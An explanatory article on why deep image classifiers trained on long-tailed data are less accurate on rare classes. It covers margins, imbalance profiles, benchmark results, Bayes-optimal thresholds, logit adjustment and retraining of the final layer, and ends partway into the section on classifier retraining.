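# Why deep networks trained on long-tailed data generalise worse on rare classes

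## What does it mean for a network to generalise worse on rare classes?

An image classifier assigns each picture to one class from a fixed list, and a deep network learns to do this from labelled examples. The network generalises well if it is roughly as accurate on new pictures as on the ones it trained on. Collections of labelled pictures rarely have equal numbers of each class. A database of species may have thousands of photographs of a common bird and a handful of a rare beetle. Data is long-tailed when a few classes have most of the examples and many classes have few. In *A Systematic Review on Long-Tailed Learning*, Zhang, Almpanidis and colleagues (2024) treat long-tailed data as a special type of imbalanced data with a large number of rare classes, and remark that researchers now often use the two terms interchangeably. The common classes are called majority or head classes, and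 the rare ones minority or tail classes. Deep networks trained on long-tailed data usually learn to label nearly every training example of the tail classes correctly, but they mislabel new pictures from those classes far more often than new pictures from the head classes.

CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, has ten classes with 5,000 training images each. To imitate a long tail, researchers delete images until the class sizes are about 5,000, 2,997, 1,797, 1,077, 646, 387, 232, 139, 83 and 50. Ye, Zhan and Chao (2021), in *Procrustean Training for Imbalanced Deep Learning*, trained a ResNet-32, a common image network, on data of this kind. By the end, its training accuracy was close to 100% on both the largest and smallest classes. Aizawa, Naito and Fukuda (2025), in *Class-wise Flooding Regularization for Imbalanced Image Classification*, trained the related ResNet-18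 on the same profile. On test images, which it had not seen in training, it recognised 92.7% from the largest class but only 7.6% from the smallest. Its average accuracy over the ten classes was 53%, which is lower than in most such experiments. Cao, Wei and colleagues obtained about 70% in *Learning Imbalanced Datasets with Label-Distribution-Aware Margin Loss* (2019).

### From image to margin

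A network of this sort works in two stages. Its many early layers turn an image $x$ into a vector $h(x)$, the feature, which in a ResNet-18 has 512 entries. The final linear layer then holds a weight vector $w_c$ and an offset $b_c$ for each class $c$ and computes a score, the logit:

$$z_c = w_c \cdot h(x) + b_c$$

The network predicts the class with the highest logit. According to *Understanding CNN Fragility When Learning With Imbalanced Data* (Dablain, Jacobson and colleagues, 2022), the early layers find features that flat boundaries can separate, and the last layer places the boundaries.

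Training adjusts all the weights to reduce a loss, most often cross-entropy. The logits become probabilities through the softmax function, and the loss on an image with true class $y$ is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to $y$:

$$\ell(x,y) = -\log \frac{e^{z_y}}{\sum_c e^{z_c}}$$

The training objective is the average of this loss over all $n$ training images. *Mini-batch Sampling Strategies for Long-Tailed Image Classification* (Yuan, 2026) rewrites that average as a sum over classes, $\sum_c (n_c/n)\,L_c$, where $n_c$ is the number of training images of class $c$ and $L_c$ is their average loss. Because every image has the same weight, the weight of a class is proportional to its size. On the CIFAR-10 profile above, the largest class has a weight of about 40% and the smallest has a weight of 0.4%.

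Cross-entropy is never exactly zero, even on an image that the network labels correctly, and for many purposes it is more useful to know by how much the right class won. That is the margin, the true class's logit minus the highest of the others:

$$\gamma(x,y) = z_y - \max_{c \neq y} z_c$$

A positive margin means a correct prediction. Cao and colleagues define the margin of a class, $\gamma_c$, as the smallest margin among its training examples, so the training error is zero when every $\gamma_c$ is positive. Margins are only comparable on a common scale, because doubling the weights and offsets of the final layer doubles every margin without changing any prediction. Cao and colleagues therefore fix the lengths of the features and the weight vectors in their method.

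### Class-size profiles

Papers usually summarise how skewed a training set is by its imbalance ratio $R$, the size of the largest class divided by the size of the smallest. In the CIFAR-10 example, $R$ is 100. Many papers write the ratio as ρ, a letter that others use for unrelated quantities. The ratio doesn't depend on the sizes of the classes in between, so benchmarks also specify a profile of class sizes.

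In the exponential profile, each class is a constant fraction of the one before it. With $K$ classes in decreasing order of size,

$$n_c = n_1 \, R^{-(c-1)/(K-1)}$$

For ten classes and $R = 100$, the constant fraction is about 0.6, which gives the sizes listed earlier. Papers round these sizes slightly differently. *Fair Subset Selection across Overlapping Categories* (2026) rounds down, which gives a total of 12,406 images, the same figure as in *Class-Specific Branch Attention for Mitigating Gradient Interference under Class Imbalance* (2026).

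In the step profile, all majority classes are equally large and all minority classes are equally small. Cao and colleagues make half of the classes minority classes by default, so CIFAR-10 with $R = 100$ has five classes of 5,000 images and five of 50. That is about twice as much data as under the exponential profile, but five classes rather than one have only 50 images. The step profile is convenient for experiments because it is clear which classes are rare.

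Two training sets with the same ratio can also differ in how many images their rarest class has. CIFAR-100, a sister collection with 100 classes, has 500 training images per class, so at $R = 100$ its rarest class keeps 5 images, while CIFAR-10's keeps 50. For collections with many classes, researchers usually sort the classes by training count into Many (over 100 images), Medium (21 to 100) and Few (20 or fewer), and report accuracy for each group. CIFAR-10 at $R = 100$ has no Few classes. For CIFAR-100 at $R = 100$, *Full Collapse Is Suboptimal* (2026) reports that its baseline, plain cross-entropy training, scores 64.6% on Many, 36.9% on Medium and 11.9% on Few.

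A profile fixes how many images each class keeps but not which ones. *[Re] Pure Noise to the Rescue of Insufficient Data* (2026), a replication study, compared the CIFAR-10 training sets behind three well-known papers, all at $R = 100$, and found images in each that the other two lacked. When a class has only 50 images, the choice of images could plausibly change its test accuracy, so small differences between papers deserve some caution.

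### What papers mean by "the gap"

Let $\hat{E}_c$ be the network's error rate on the training images of class $c$, and $E_c$ its error rate on new images of that class. Cao and colleagues assume, as most of this literature does, that the training and test images of a class come from the same distribution, so only the proportions of the classes change between training and testing.

The class generalisation gap is a class's test error minus its training error, $G_c = E_c - \hat{E}_c$. It compares the network with itself on old and new images of one class. The gap between classes is the minority's test error minus the majority's, $E_{\min} - E_{\text{maj}}$, and it needs no training error at all. A line of algebra connects them:

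$$E_{\min} - E_{\text{maj}} = (G_{\min} - G_{\text{maj}}) + (\hat{E}_{\min} - \hat{E}_{\text{maj}})$$

If the network fits every training image, the last bracket vanishes. The gap between classes is then exactly the difference of the two class generalisation gaps, and it makes no difference which of the two a paper reports. If the fit is only nearly perfect, with training error of at most 2% in each class, the two can differ by at most 2 points. (In a class of 50 images, a single misfit is already 2%.)

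When a network does not fit its training data almost perfectly, the difference in test error between classes can be far from the difference in their generalisation gaps (test error minus training error). Suppose that two classifiers each get 40% of minority test images and 8% of majority test images wrong, a difference of 32 points. The first made no training errors, so its generalisation gaps are 40 and 8 points, which also differ by 32. The second got 35% of the minority's and 6% of the majority's training images wrong, so its generalisation gaps are only 5 and 2 points, and 29 of the 32 points were already present in its training error. The two classifiers would presumably need different remedies.

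The gap between classes is also an imperfect measure, because some classes are harder than others whatever their size. In the run by Aizawa and colleagues, the class with about 232 images in the full profile reached 56% test accuracy, while the one with about 387 reached 41%. One way to avoid this problem is to compare the same class under two training sets, as Dablain and colleagues did when they trained identical networks on balanced and imbalanced versions of the same collection.

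A third usage, called feature deviation here, refers to a difference between a class's training and test features rather than an error rate. In *Efficient Augmentation for Imbalanced Deep Learning* (2022), the "generalization gap" is the difference between a class's training and test images at the layer that produces the features. *Dual Compensation Residual Networks for Class Imbalanced Learning* (2023) reports a similar quantity, feature drift, which is the distance between a class's average training feature and its average test feature, and finds that it grows as the class gets smaller. Feature deviation may well contribute to errors, but it does not measure them, because test features can move a long way from the training features without crossing a decision boundary, while a slight shift is enough to cause a mistake where the margin is thin.

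### Why the test set is balanced

Most long-tailed image benchmarks make only the training set imbalanced. The CIFAR-10 test set, for example, keeps its 1,000 images per class, so plain accuracy on it is the average of the ten class accuracies. Zhang, Kang and colleagues (2021) say in *Deep Long-Tailed Learning* that the measure should treat each class equally. For imbalanced test sets, they suggest measures such as macro accuracy, which is the average of the per-class accuracies.

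An imbalanced test set can hide the problem almost completely. Cao and colleagues removed 90% of the negative reviews from a training set of IMDB film reviews, then trained a network to tell positive reviews from negative. It misclassified 2.86% of the positive test reviews and 70.78% of the negative ones. If the test set had the same ten-to-one mix as the training set, the overall error would be 9.0%, almost the same as the 9.1% error from labelling every review positive. The average of the two classes' error rates, 36.8%, is a fairer measure of what the network learned.

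With ten classes, too, average accuracy depends on how the classes are weighted. The class accuracies that Aizawa and colleagues measured average about 80% when weighted by class frequency in the training set, but 53% when weighted equally. *Distilling Long-tailed Datasets* (2024) includes an extreme case, on a CIFAR-10 test set cut to between 5 and 1,000 images per class. One model put every image in the largest class and still scored 44.7%, though it would have scored 10% on a balanced test set. Such a test set also measures accuracy on the rare classes imprecisely. With five test images, one more mistake changes a class's error rate by 20 percentage points, whereas with 1,000 the sampling error is under 2 points.

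Overall accuracy is the right measure when classes will appear in their training proportions and every mistake matters equally, but for a doctor looking for a rare cancer, some mistakes matter more than others. Balancing the test set does not create the gap, because each $E_c$ is measured on one class and does not depend on the other classes in the test set. Balancing does introduce a mismatch, since the training loss weights classes by frequency and the test weights them equally. Some of the rare-class error may come from that mismatch alone.

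### Underfitting and overfitting

A classifier with high test error on a rare class may be underfitting the class, which means it gets many of the training examples wrong too. Or it may be overfitting, which means it gets the training examples right but fails on new ones.

A simple model with plenty of data can be expected to underfit. Suppose a classifier can only set a threshold on a single measurement, and the measurements of two classes overlap. Wherever the threshold goes, some training examples fall on the wrong side. With 5,000 examples of one class and 50 of the other, the total number of mistakes is smallest when the threshold is well inside the rare class's range, so the classifier misclassifies many of the 50. It will misclassify new examples of the rare class at about the same rate. The difference in error between the classes is therefore large, but the class generalisation gaps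 are close to zero. *A statistical theory of overfitting for imbalanced classification* (Lyu, Zhou and Zhong, 2025) draws a more general contrast, based on how the dimension (the number of entries in the feature vector) compares with the number of examples. When the dimension is far smaller, training and test error are nearly equal. When the two numbers are comparable, training error is lower than test error, and a linear classifier can often separate the training data perfectly.

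Deep networks are generally overparameterised, meaning they have enough adjustable weights to fit every training example, including the 50 images of a rare class. Mustapha, Hasan and colleagues (2026) observe in *On the Impact of Class Imbalance on the Learning Dynamics* that earlier work on classical methods mostly blamed underfitting, while accounts of deep networks are divided between underfitting and overfitting. They trained small fully connected networks on 30 two-class data sets, which were tables of measurements rather than images, and tracked each class separately. The networks classified at least 99% of the majority class's training examples correctly within three passes through the data. On most of the data sets, accuracy on the minority class's training examples first dropped to zero and recovered only later. The networks eventually fitted both classes almost perfectly, but they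 were generally less accurate on new minority examples than on new majority ones. The overall pattern is more reliable than any single result because some of the data sets are tiny, including one with only seven minority examples, which leaves one or two for testing.

Ye and colleagues saw the same order of events on CIFAR-10. For much of training, their network misclassified most of the smallest class's 50 images as larger classes, and it fitted them only near the end. Part of the disagreement over underfitting and overfitting may therefore come from measuring at different points in training. A network stopped early can underfit a class that it would later have overfitted, so a claim of either kind needs to report the training error for that class.

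A network that fits all its training examples can still generalise well on the rare class. On the third most imbalanced of Mustapha and colleagues' 30 data sets, with $R$ of about 110, the network learned both classes at the same pace and did well on new examples of each. The two classes in that set lie far apart, so a boundary drawn from a few examples can be quite inaccurate and still separate them.

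## How large is the gap on image benchmarks, and does the imbalance ratio predict it?

Most published measurements of the gap on images come from five long-tailed benchmarks. Researchers made four of them by deleting images from larger collections. The fifth, a collection of wildlife photographs, was already long-tailed. All five have balanced test sets.

### The five benchmarks

CIFAR-10-LT and CIFAR-100-LT are long-tailed ("LT") versions of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 that follow the exponential profile. In *Class-Balanced Loss Based on Effective Number of Samples*, Cui, Jia and colleagues (2019) reduced the training sets to imbalance ratios of 10, 20, 50, 100 and 200 and left the test sets whole. The share of images a class keeps depends on its position in the label list, so the same classes are rare every time. In CIFAR-10-LT, airplanes are always the largest class and trucks the smallest.

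ImageNet-LT is a subset of ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million training photographs of objects in 1,000 classes. *Large-Scale Long-Tailed Recognition in an Open World* (2019) introduced the subset, which keeps about 9% of the images. Its class sizes follow a Pareto distribution, a power law under which a few classes are large and most are small. Places-LT is a similar subset of Places-2, a collection of scene photographs. According to *Long-Tailed Recognition Using Class-Balanced Experts* (2020), class sizes run from 1,280 images down to 5 in ImageNet-LT and from 4,980 down to 5 in Places-LT. The Few classes, those with 20 images or fewer, make up 14% of the classes in ImageNet-LT but hold 1.4% of its images. In Places-LT, the figures are 19% and 1.3%.

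iNaturalist 2018 contains photographs of 8,142 species of plants and animals. Van Horn, Mac Aodha and colleagues (2017), in *The iNaturalist Species Classification and Detection Dataset*, describe the previous year's edition. Its photographs came from all over the world and from many types of camera, and volunteers checked the species names. The imbalance is natural, because some species are more abundant and easier to photograph than others.

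| Benchmark | Classes | Training images | R | Test images per class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-LT | 10 | 12,406 | 100 | 1,000 |
| CIFAR-100-LT | 100 | just under 11,000 | 100 | 100 |
| ImageNet-LT | 1,000 | 115,846 | 256 | 50 |
| Places-LT | 365 | 62,500 | 996 | 100 |
| iNaturalist 2018 | 8,142 | 437,513 | 500 | 3 |

The table gives the two CIFAR benchmarks at R = 100, the ratio that papers report most often. The other ratios come from the survey by Zhang and colleagues. For iNaturalist, papers report accuracy on the official validation set, which has three images per species, so the measured accuracy on a single species can only be 0, 33, 67 or 100%. Averages over large groups of species are still fairly precise.

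### Accuracy by class size

*Full Collapse Is Suboptimal* collects the accuracy of plain cross-entropy training on the four benchmarks other than CIFAR-10-LT. The rows below are ordered by R.

| Benchmark | R | Many | Medium | Few | Many minus Few |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100-LT | 100 | 64.6% | 36.9% | 11.9% | 52.7 points |
| ImageNet-LT | 256 | 65.9% | 37.5% | 7.7% | 58.2 points |
| iNaturalist 2018 | 500 | 75.7% | 66.9% | 61.7% | 14.0 points |
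| Places-LT | 996 | 45.7% | 27.3% | 8.2% | 37.5 points |

These baselines come from earlier papers that used a ResNeXt-50 on ImageNet-LT, a ResNet-50 on iNaturalist and a much deeper ResNet-152 on Places-LT, so differences of a few points between rows mean little. The tables do not include training accuracy, so the last column shows accuracy gaps between classes, not each class's generalisation gap.

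The imbalance ratio does not predict the gap across these benchmarks. The two with the largest ratios have the smallest gaps (last column). Places-LT has about ten times the ratio of CIFAR-100-LT, but its gap is 15 points smaller. iNaturalist has five times the ratio of CIFAR-100-LT and about a quarter of the gap.

The gap on Places-LT looks mild partly because it is measured in percentage points. It can't be larger than the accuracy on the Many classes, which is only 45.7%. Dividing Few accuracy by Many accuracy avoids that limit and gives 18% on both CIFAR-100-LT and Places-LT, 12% on ImageNet-LT and 82% on iNaturalist. Places-LT no longer looks mild by this measure, but the order of the datasets still does not follow the imbalance ratio R.

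### What else differs between the benchmarks

The smallest class has five images in each of CIFAR-100-LT, ImageNet-LT and Places-LT, so their imbalance ratios differ only because their largest classes have 500, 1,280 and 4,980 images. The rare classes (the Few group) average 10 to 12 images on all three benchmarks, and accuracy on them is also similar, between 7.7% and 11.9%. On these benchmarks, the number of images in a rare class seems to predict its accuracy better than the imbalance ratio does.

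The number of training images per class does not fully explain accuracy, though. The Many classes average about 400 images each in Places-LT and about 230 in ImageNet-LT, yet accuracy on them is 20 points lower in Places-LT, presumably because scenes are harder to tell apart than objects. This is despite the Places-LT network starting from weights trained on the full ImageNet, which should raise its accuracy. The Few classes of iNaturalist have at most 20 images each, as in the other two datasets, but the network classifies 61.7% of their test images correctly.

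The number of classes may also affect the gap, because more classes mean more ways to be wrong. However, iNaturalist has by far the most classes and the smallest gap, so any such effect does not dominate. A rough check comes from Cui and colleagues, who trained the same network on CIFAR-100 images with 20 broad labels instead of the 100 narrow ones. The task was easier with fewer classes: at R = 100, the average test error was 51.6% with 20 labels and 61.7% with 100. The broad classes also start with five times as many images each, so the number of classes alone does not explain the 10-point difference. Having fewer classes did not reduce the effect of the ratio, since error rose between R = 10 and R = 200 by 24 points with 20 labels and by 21 points with 100.

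The small gap on iNaturalist is the hardest to explain, because its species look alike, which should make rare ones easy to confuse with common ones. One possible reason is that extreme class sizes are unusual in iNaturalist. The average species has 54 training images, compared with 116 per class in ImageNet-LT and 171 in Places-LT, so a rare species competes mostly with species that are not much more common. Similar species may also share visual features, in which case photographs of a common beetle would help the network recognise a rare one. Both explanations are guesses, and testing them would require subsampling iNaturalist to several class-size distributions and training the same network on each.

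Another problem with every row of the table is that the Many and Few groups contain different classes, and the Few classes may simply be harder.

### Changing the ratio within one collection

Varying R within one collection removes many of these differences. Cui and colleagues trained a ResNet-32 with cross-entropy at each ratio and measured the average error on the balanced test set.

| R | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100, 20 broad labels | CIFAR-100 |
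|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.6% | – | 29.1% |
| 10 | 13.6% | 33.8% | 44.3% |
| 20 | 17.8% | 38.2% | 48.9% |
| 50 | 25.2% | 46.0% | 56.2% |
| 100 | 29.6% | 51.6% | 61.7% |
| 200 | 34.3% | 57.9% | 65.2% |

Here the imbalance ratio R predicts error well. From R = 10 upwards, each doubling of R adds roughly 3.5 to 6.5 points of error in every column, so error grows approximately with the logarithm of R. *A Theoretical and Empirical Taxonomy of Imbalance in Binary Classification* (Bandolo Essomba and Fokoué, 2026) derives a two-class error formula that also includes the logarithm of the ratio, with separate terms for sample size and the distance between the classes.

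The figures average error over all classes, so they don't measure the gap directly. But the largest class keeps all its images at every ratio, so most of the increase probably comes from the smaller ones. Raising R under the exponential profile also removes data, which is a more serious problem. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images at R = 1, about 20,400 at R = 10, 12,400 at R = 100 and 11,200 at R = 200. The jump in error from R = 1 to R = 10 therefore reflects both unequal classes and the loss of 60% of the images. From R = 100 to R = 200, the total falls by only a tenth, but the smallest class shrinks from 50 images to 25 and average error rises by almost 5 points.

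In *A systematic study of the class imbalance problem in convolutional neural networks*, Buda, Maki and Mazurowski (2017) tried to separate the effect of the imbalance ratio from that of the amount of data. They compared the step profile with a linear one, in which each class has a fixed number of images fewer than the one before it. When half the classes are minority classes, the two profiles have the same ratio and the same total number of images, but the step profile reduced performance much more.

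They measured the area under the ROC curve (AUC), averaged over all classes. For one class, AUC is the probability that the network gives a random image of that class a higher score for the class than it gives a random image from outside it. AUC does not depend on a threshold for choosing a class, so the damage they found is not due only to the network choosing common classes too readily.

The linear profile also produced the clearest case of a large ratio doing little harm. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, average AUC hardly fell when Buda and colleagues raised R to 5,000, which left a single training image in the smallest class. The second-smallest class still had about 556 images, so only one class out of ten was extremely rare. Performance fell further at the same ratio when more of the classes were minority classes.

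The difficulty of the task also mattered a great deal. The digits in MNIST are much easier to tell apart than the photographs of animals and vehicles in CIFAR-10, and Buda and colleagues found that the imbalance ratio had to be about 100 times larger on MNIST to cause a similar drop. Both datasets have ten classes, and both had up to 5,000 training images per class in these experiments. The networks differed, but hardly enough to explain a factor of 100.

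On ImageNet, training on the original collection gave an AUC of 99.5. AUC was 99.4 when 100 of the 1,000 classes had a tenth as many images as each of the others, 96.3 when 800 classes had a fiftieth as many, and between 90.1 and 90.7 when 900 had a hundredth as many. The most imbalanced of these training sets had only about a tenth of the original images, so the decline again reflects both imbalance and the loss of data.

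Buda and colleagues also used oversampling to separate the effect of unequal class proportions from the effect of having fewer images. Oversampling repeats the images of rare classes during training until every class appears equally often, which removes the imbalance without adding new images. On MNIST and CIFAR-10 it improved AUC in almost every setting, so unequal proportions do some harm by themselves. It did not restore performance to the level of training on the full balanced collection, so the missing images also matter. On the most imbalanced ImageNet sets, oversampling lowered AUC by about 2 points, but Buda and colleagues warn that differences of that size could be due to variation between runs.

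Cao and colleagues compared the step profile with the exponential one, and measured average error.

| Collection and ratio | Exponential | Step |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, R = 10 | 13.6% | 17.5% |
| CIFAR-10, R = 100 | 29.6% | 36.7% |
| CIFAR-100, R = 10 | 44.3% | 45.4% |
| CIFAR-100, R = 100 | 61.7% | 61.5% |

On CIFAR-10 at R = 100, the step profile gives 7 points more error even though it has more images in total, presumably because five of its classes have only 50 images, rather than one. On CIFAR-100 the two profiles give almost the same error, although the step profile again has about twice the data. Under the step profile, 50 of the CIFAR-100 classes have five training images each. A network that recognised none of the test images from those classes and 77% of those from the other 50 would have an average error of 61.5%. The real result may be close to that, since the same kind of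 network averages 71% accuracy when trained on the full balanced dataset.

Cao and colleagues' exponential figures match those of Cui and colleagues to within 0.01 points, which suggests that they reused the earlier results and ran only the step experiments themselves, in different software. The change of software could account for a point or so of the difference, but probably not for the 7 points on CIFAR-10.

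### The same classes with and without imbalance

Dablain and colleagues trained the same network on balanced and imbalanced versions of three datasets, keeping the classes fixed. On CIFAR-10, average test accuracy fell from 92.7% with balanced training data to 72.6% at R = 100. On SVHN, which contains street photographs of house numbers, it fell from 94.9% to 83.3%, also at R = 100. On CelebA, where the task was to tell men from women in photographs of people with black hair, it fell from 96.9% to 87.7% at R = 20.

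CIFAR-10 lost almost twice as many points to imbalance as SVHN, although both have ten classes, the same imbalance ratio and profile, and largest classes of similar size (5,000 and 4,600 images). As with MNIST, imbalance had less effect on digit recognition.

For the rarest class alone, the results on the two datasets are much closer. The network correctly labelled 96% of that class's training images and 62.3% of its test images on CIFAR-10, compared with 100% and 61.5% on SVHN. SVHN's advantage must therefore have come mainly from the mid-sized classes. For the largest CIFAR-10 class, Dablain and colleagues report 98.2% on training images and 94.1% on test images, but their table does not make clear whether these figures come from the balanced or the imbalanced run. If they come from the imbalanced run, the class generalisation gap is 34 points for the smallest class and 4 points for the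 largest.

Accuracy on a single rare class also varies widely between experiments. Aizawa and colleagues' network, trained on the same CIFAR-10 profile, recognised only 7.6% of the images in the smallest class, against 62.3% for Dablain and colleagues' network. The two experiments used different networks, and Dablain and colleagues kept the version of theirs from the pass through the data that gave the best average accuracy over the classes. When they replaced cross-entropy with focal loss, which gives less weight to images that the network already classifies confidently, average accuracy fell by only 2 points, but accuracy on the smallest class fell from 62.3% to 39.3%. The gap between the largest and smallest class can therefore differ by tens of points even when the dataset, imbalance ratio and profile are the same.

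The comparison with balanced CIFAR-10 cannot show how much of the loss in performance comes from imbalance itself, because the imbalanced version also has only a quarter as many images. A balanced training set the same size as the imbalanced one, with about 1,240 images per class, would be a better control.

### Class gaps in balanced data

Networks trained on balanced data also have large accuracy gaps between classes. In *Balanced Data, Imbalanced Spectra*, Kaushik, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested 11 pretrained image networks on ImageNet, where the largest class is less than twice the size of the smallest. When they ranked the 1,000 classes by accuracy for each network, the top 100 averaged 97.4% and the bottom 100 averaged 44.1%.

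That 53-point difference is about as large as the Many-minus-Few gap on CIFAR-100-LT, but the two numbers are not comparable. Kaushik and colleagues grouped classes by accuracy, which makes the difference as large as possible, whereas Many and Few are grouped by number of training images. Chance also widens the 53-point difference a little, because each class has only 50 test images. The result does show that classes of nearly equal size can differ greatly in difficulty.

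This undermines the benchmark figures less when each group contains more classes. ImageNet-LT has 391 Many classes and 136 Few classes. If class accuracies under balanced training have a standard deviation of 15 points, which roughly fits the averages above, and difficulty had no influence on which classes became rare, the two groups would typically differ by about 1.5 points by chance. That is negligible beside the 58-point gap. On CIFAR-10-LT, comparing the largest class with the smallest involves one class on each side, and a difference of 15 points or more in difficulty would be unremarkable. Buda and colleagues addressed this on MNIST by choosing the minority classes at random and repeating each experiment 50 times, but on CIFAR-10 they always used the same minority classes.

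Averaging does not help if rarer classes also tend to be harder, as they might in iNaturalist. A species that is hard to photograph could have fewer and less clear training images, so part of the 14-point gap there may not be due to training counts.

Measuring each class's difficulty once and subtracting it is not safe either, because difficulty depends on the network as well as the class. On average, 31% of the classes differed by more than 100 places in the ranking between two of the 11 networks. Kaushik and colleagues also analysed a linear classifier for two classes whose examples vary by different amounts. In this model, the effects of imbalance and difficulty do not simply add up. Unequal training counts can widen or narrow the existing gap, depending on which class is rarer, and in one of the three settings they had little effect on it.

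### The best accuracies on rare classes

Newer training methods reach much higher Few accuracy than the cross-entropy baselines. The table gives the highest Few accuracy that *Full Collapse Is Suboptimal* lists for each benchmark, and the same method's accuracy on the Many classes.

| Benchmark | Few, cross-entropy | Few, highest | Many, same method | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100-LT | 11.9% | 32.6% | 72.6% | 40.0 points |
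| ImageNet-LT | 7.7% | 41.5% | 62.5% | 21.0 points |
| Places-LT | 8.2% | 35.5% | 44.1% | 8.6 points |
| iNaturalist 2018 | 61.7% | 73.3% | 74.0% | 0.7 points |

The highest accuracies on CIFAR-100-LT and ImageNet-LT come from weight balancing, a 2022 method that keeps the final layer's weight vectors at similar lengths for all classes. The highest on Places-LT and iNaturalist come from the paper's own method, which enforces larger margins for rarer classes. On CIFAR-100-LT, some of the improvement may be due to a larger network. On the other three benchmarks, accuracy on Few classes rose by 12 to 34 points without additional photographs of the rare classes, while accuracy on Many classes fell by less than 4. Methods built on large pretrained models may be more accurate, but the tables do not cover them.

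## How much of the gap is a misplaced decision boundary?

The decision boundary between two classes is the set of features for which their logits are equal. A network can mislabel a new image of a rare class because this boundary is in the wrong place, or because the image's feature lies among those of another class, where no sensible boundary would help. Researchers separate the two causes by keeping the features fixed and changing only the boundary.

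### An ideal classifier also errs more on the rare class

Some of the gap would exist even without overfitting. Suppose that each example is a single number $x$. In the minority class, $x$ follows a normal distribution with mean 1.75 and variance 1, and in the majority class the mean is −1.75 and the variance is the same. The minority makes up 15% of the examples, so π = 0.15. Someone who knows all this exactly, and wants as few mistakes as possible overall, should choose the minority whenever

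$$\pi \, p(x \mid \text{min}) > (1-\pi)\, p(x \mid \text{maj})$$

The logarithm of the ratio of the two densities is $\tfrac{1}{2}\left[(x+1.75)^2-(x-1.75)^2\right]$, which simplifies to $3.5x$. The best threshold is therefore

$$t = \frac{\ln\left((1-\pi)/\pi\right)}{3.5} = \frac{\ln(0.85/0.15)}{3.5} \approx 0.50$$

With equal classes the threshold would be 0, halfway between the means. Imbalance moves it about 0.50 towards the minority mean.

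| Threshold | Minority error | Majority error | Overall error at 15:85 | Average of the two errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 10.5% | 1.2% | 2.6% | 5.9% |
| 0 | 4.0% | 4.0% | 4.0% | 4.0% |

Among 1,000 examples in the training proportions, moving the threshold from 0 to 0.50 adds about 10 mistakes on the minority class and removes about 24 on the majority. This lowers the overall error rate if new examples arrive in the same proportions, but raises it on a balanced test set.

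The size of the effect depends on both the imbalance and the overlap between the classes. With the same two distributions and R = 100, the threshold moves to 1.32, and the error rates become 33% for the minority and 0.1% for the majority. If π stays at 0.15 but the means are at ±1, the error rates are 45% for the minority and 3% for the majority. With means at ±3, they fall to 0.3% and 0.05%, so the imbalance hardly matters. This fits the finding of Buda and colleagues that imbalance does far less harm on MNIST, where the classes are easy to tell apart, than on CIFAR-10.

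Like the simple threshold classifier described earlier, the ideal classifier gets rare training examples wrong about as often as new ones. A deep network usually fits all the rare training examples, but its boundary can still be misplaced. When there is empty space between the training examples of two classes, many boundaries fit the training data perfectly, and some are closer to the rare class than others.

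### Logit adjustment

The correction for this effect is logit adjustment, an old idea that Menon, Jayasumana and colleagues (2020), in *Long-Tail Learning via Logit Adjustment*, adapted to deep networks on long-tailed data. Cross-entropy training pushes the softmax probabilities towards the true probability of each class given the image, in a world where classes have their training frequencies. By Bayes' rule, that probability is proportional to the class frequency $n_c/n$ times the probability of the image given the class. On a balanced test set the frequency is irrelevant, and the best guess is the class that makes the image most probable. Since logits are on a logarithmic scale, dividing out the frequency means subtracting its logarithm:

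$$\text{prediction} = \arg\max_c \left[ z_c - \tau \log (n_c/n) \right]$$

With τ = 1 and accurate probabilities, this adjustment minimises the average of the class error rates. In the two-Gaussian example, it moves the threshold from 0.50 back to 0. On CIFAR-10 with R = 100, it raises the smallest class's score by ln 100, or about 4.6, relative to the largest class's.

The multiplier τ is there because deep networks often produce inaccurate probabilities. If a network is overconfident, its logits are too far apart, and a shift of 4.6 may be too small to change many predictions, in which case a larger τ works better.

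Menon and colleagues also built the adjustment into the training loss:

$$\ell(x,y) = -\log \frac{e^{z_y + \tau \log (n_y/n)}}{\sum_c e^{z_c + \tau \log (n_c/n)}}$$

During training, the loss adds a bonus to the logits of common classes, so the network must give a rare class a higher logit to overcome it. At test time, the network predicts the class with the highest logit, without the bonus. With τ = 1, this loss is also called Balanced Softmax.

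Training with the bonus is the same as training an ordinary classifier whose logits already include it, and then subtracting it. The two versions therefore give the same predictions if the loss has a single minimum. But a deep network's loss has many minima, and the bonus can lead training to a different one, with different features.

The two adjustments also behave differently when training continues for a very long time. Mor and Carmon (2025), in *An Analytical Model for Overparameterized Learning Under Class Imbalance*, point out that on separable data, a linear classifier trained with the adjusted loss converges to the same boundary as one trained with plain cross-entropy. This is the max-margin boundary, which keeps the closest training examples as far away as possible. The two losses converge to it because logits keep growing once every training example is correct, while the bonus stays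 fixed and eventually becomes negligible. An adjustment after training does move the boundary if it is large enough relative to the logits, and Mor and Carmon derive near-optimal adjustments for high-dimensional data. Real training runs stop long before this limit, which is presumably why the adjusted loss works in practice.

Menon and colleagues first tested the idea on two overlapping clouds of points in the plane, with 5% of the points in the minority class. A linear classifier trained with the adjusted loss found nearly the ideal boundary for the average error, while one trained with plain cross-entropy did not. They then trained a ResNet-32 on the CIFAR benchmarks with R = 100 and a ResNet-50 on the other two image benchmarks. The table gives the test error, averaged over classes.

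| Method | CIFAR-10-LT | CIFAR-100-LT | ImageNet-LT | iNaturalist 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 27.2% | 61.6% | 53.1% | 38.7% |
| Adjusted after training, τ = 1 | 22.6% | 58.2% | 49.7% | 34.0% |
| Adjusted after training, best τ | 19.1% | 57.9% | 49.6% | 33.8% |
| Adjusted in the loss, τ = 1 | 22.3% | 56.1% | 48.9% | 33.6% |

The second and third rows are the clearest evidence that the boundary is misplaced, because they keep the cross-entropy network's features and final-layer weights and change only one offset per class. With the best τ, this change reduces error by 3.6 to 8.1 points. The third row may slightly overstate the gain, since Menon and colleagues seem to have picked the best τ from the test results, but even with τ fixed at 1 the error falls by at least 3.4 points on every benchmark.

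### Retraining only the final layer

Changing an offset shifts a decision boundary but doesn't rotate it. Imbalance could also have pointed the final layer's weight vectors, one for each class, in poor directions. Classifier retraining (cRT), a method from 2020, corrects both the offsets and the weight vectors. It first trains the whole network on the long-tailed data, sampling every image with equal probability. It then freezes the layers that compute the features and retrains the final layer, sampling every class equally often. Because both stages use the same training images and the features stay fixed in the second, any improvement comes from the final layer.

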